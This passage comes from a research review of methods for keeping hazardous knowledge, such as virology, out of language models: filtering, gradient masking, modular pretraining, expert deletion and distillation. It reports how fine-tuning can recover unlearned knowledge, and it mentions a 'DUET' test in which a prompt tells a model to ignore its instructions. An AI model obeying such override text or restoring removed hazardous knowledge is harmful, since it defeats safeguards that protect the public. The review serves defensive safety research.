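They also measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring each model's medical loss back to the level of an unfiltered model. Token filtering required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity, but document filtering required only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, though the two teams used different subjects, models and unlearning methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable. One plausible reason for the gap is that many more documents mention medicine in passing than mention the biology of weapons.

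The method is sensitive to labelling errors. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding a few more errors at random made filtering noticeably less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but the model then learns somewhat less about other subjects.

### Reserving weights for a topic

When developers filter training data, the model still learns from any hazardous document the classifier misses. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers with a good reason to use it. Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing in 2024 to address both problems. It directs what a model learns about a topic into chosen weights, which the developer can keep in the version for trusted users and delete from the public one.

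Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a few neurons and an attention head in every block for the topic, and sort documents into three groups:

- For documents that are clearly about the topic, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- For documents that are clearly about something else, the reserved weights are off, and the other weights learn to manage without them.
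- For documents of uncertain topic, training proceeds as normal.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Ghosal and colleagues tried gradient masking on repeated stories, but it failed partly because the general neurons came to rely on the memorization neurons, which were active for every text. Periods of training without the reserved weights probably prevent much of this reliance.

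Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other without articles about biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given level of general performance, deleting the reserved weights left the model worse at biology than either filtered model. The method needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

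The model was also slow to relearn the deleted knowledge. Fine-tuning on a mixture that was half biology took 350 steps to restore its knowledge of biology, the same as for the stricter filter, compared with 325 for the weaker filter and 50 for RMU. Some of this resistance may come from the model being slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, and its later relearning matched that of the weaker filter.

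The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missed documents. In a smaller experiment, the topic to remove was Spanish, in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

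965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage seems to be lower with reserved weights because the labelled stories make those weights good at Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text then mostly changes them too. Measurements of how strongly each kind of text changed each group of weights support this. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These results may not carry over to hazardous knowledge, because virology is much harder to tell from medicine than Spanish is from English.

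### Several topics in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each topic its own small module beside the main feed-forward block. With x as the input to a layer, its output is

h = E₁(x) + m₂·E₂(x) + … + m_N·E_N(x),

where E₁ is the main block, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 otherwise. They trained a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced every combination of the four, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

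In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering its topic out of the training data. Larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model on the removed topics, while the gap on other topics stayed small. Removal also withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning did, though the fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge, in models with up to 32 billion weights.

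In an experiment with children's stories, a model learned most of what it needed to predict stories about deadlines from stories on other topics. Roland and colleagues express a model's loss on a topic as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. For stories about deadlines, the figure was 0.61 with that module switched off and 0.65 for a model that had never trained on such stories. Filtering and deletion remove only what the topic's own documents add, which may be little for a kind of children's story and is presumably much more for virology.

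### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods all have to be in place before training begins. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to confine a topic after pretraining, using mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many small feed-forward blocks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers add eight experts to every layer, copied from those used more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones. They then delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

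The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. "Further fine-tuning" means 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, after further fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
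| RMU alone, after further fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Further fine-tuning before the final deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the developer reattaches the new experts after RMU, does all the fine-tuning, and deletes them just before release. Hazardous knowledge that returns during fine-tuning then goes mostly into the experts and is deleted with them. But someone who downloads the public model and fine-tunes it doesn't have those experts, so the fourth row is probably a better guide to what they could recover.

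The fourth row also suggests that only part of the knowledge was in the deleted experts. Deleting them lowered accuracy by only 9 to 20 points, and RMU caused the rest of the drop. In two of the three models, fine-tuning on unrelated material then returned accuracy almost exactly to its level after deletion alone. Gemma 4 fit this pattern less well. The most likely explanation is that deletion removed part of the knowledge and RMU only hid the rest, though Jin and colleagues did not test this directly. Confinement seems to work much better when it starts before the knowledge has spread.

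### Training a new model on an unlearned model's outputs

A third approach accepts that unlearning hides knowledge and leaves the hidden part behind by moving to new weights. It uses distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for the next token. At each position, the student lowers

KL = Σ p_teacher(x) · log(p_teacher(x) / p_student(x)),

summed over all possible tokens x. The result is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

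In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained two student models to imitate a teacher that had trained only on English. One student started with random weights, and the other already knew English and Korean. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly on English and Korean text. When the researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialized student was about as slow as the teacher.

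The two students gave almost the same outputs but stored different things. This is a serious problem for any definition of unlearning based only on behaviour, because a model can behave just like one that never saw the material and still have most of it in its weights.

Developers who want to remove hazardous knowledge do not have such a teacher, so Lee and colleagues used a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning instead. New students trained on its outputs relearned the knowledge much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on the quality of the teacher. In an arithmetic version, where the models had to forget multiplication and division, the student of a teacher unlearned with RMU was less resistant to relearning than the other students. RMU had damaged that teacher's addition and subtraction and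 left some of the unwanted ability.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair longer. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, a big saving over filtering. However, the main experiments used models with about 100 million weights and subjects that are easy to separate, so the costs could look different for virology in a large model.

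*DUET* (2026) also distils a teacher that withholds information, but its teacher is an ordinary model prompted to do so. When a second prompt told the model to ignore its instructions, the teacher stopped withholding the information but the student did not, though this is an easier test to pass than relearning.

### Facts that no document states

Filters check one document at a time, but general knowledge often comes from many documents together. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the outcomes of individual coin flips. No training example stated whether the coin was biased, but the models could afterwards classify it as fair or biased. In another task, a model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions, without writing out any reasoning.

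Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A single head is only 1.4 times as likely from this coin as from a fair one, and a tail is 0.6 times as likely. But after 100 flips with 70 heads, the evidence for the biased coin over the fair one is

1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰ ≈ 3,700 to 1.

A filter for documents that reveal the bias would find none. Even if it removed half of the flips at random, the remaining evidence would typically favour the biased coin by about 60 to 1. To keep the model from learning the bias, a developer would have to recognise in advance that the flips matter and remove nearly all of them. Reserved weights have the same weakness, because documents that look harmless train the general weights.

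Later studies found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models trained to make risky choices could report that they were risk-seeking. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain patterns they meet later. So filtering might also have to account for what a model could infer by combining a document with what it already knows.

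It is unclear whether any of this lets a model reconstruct hazardous knowledge. Every flip of a coin gives direct evidence of its bias, which is a single number, whereas a laboratory procedure has many steps, and harmless documents may contain no trace of some of them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models provide some evidence that reconstruction is difficult. They scored near chance on the harder form of the biology test, so they had not put together whatever hints remained in their data. But the models were weak by current standards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether unsafe abilities can emerge from filtered data.

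Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as their models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights. They warn, however, that the trend might reverse in models capable enough to learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. They mention GPT-2, which picked up some French although its developers had trained it on English documents with only occasional French phrases.

### Why a topic may be easier to confine than a text

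Memorization sinks, which reserve neurons for individual texts, need an identifier for each text and handle near-duplicates poorly. Topic labels avoid this problem because ten slightly different copies of a virology article all get the same label. A topic also has thousands of documents that update the same reserved weights, so those weights have time to learn it well. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the same weights as labelled Spanish text. A private letter doesn't have thousands of related documents, so a copy that was missed in labelling would probably train the general weights like any other English text. This is an inference, since none of these studies removed both a topic and a single letter from the same model.

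Removing a topic also requires less separation than removing a single document. To delete a letter properly, a developer has to remove its wording and private details while keeping the English and any public facts the model learned from it. With virology, the developer can remove both the wording of the articles and the knowledge in them. The experiments therefore show that one subject can be separated from others. Because both kinds of memory may be removed with the subject, they do not show that recall and general knowledge are separate in the weights.

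Developers may also want to remove narrower behaviours, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work less well for these than for broad areas of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can develop without any particular fact.

Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model mainly reduces its accuracy in related subjects. In Jin and colleagues' biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of a general knowledge test but accounted for 57–75% of the lost accuracy. A public model without hazardous virology may therefore also be a worse tutor for medical students. Separating hazardous from useful knowledge could be even harder in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need to understand many of the same flaws.
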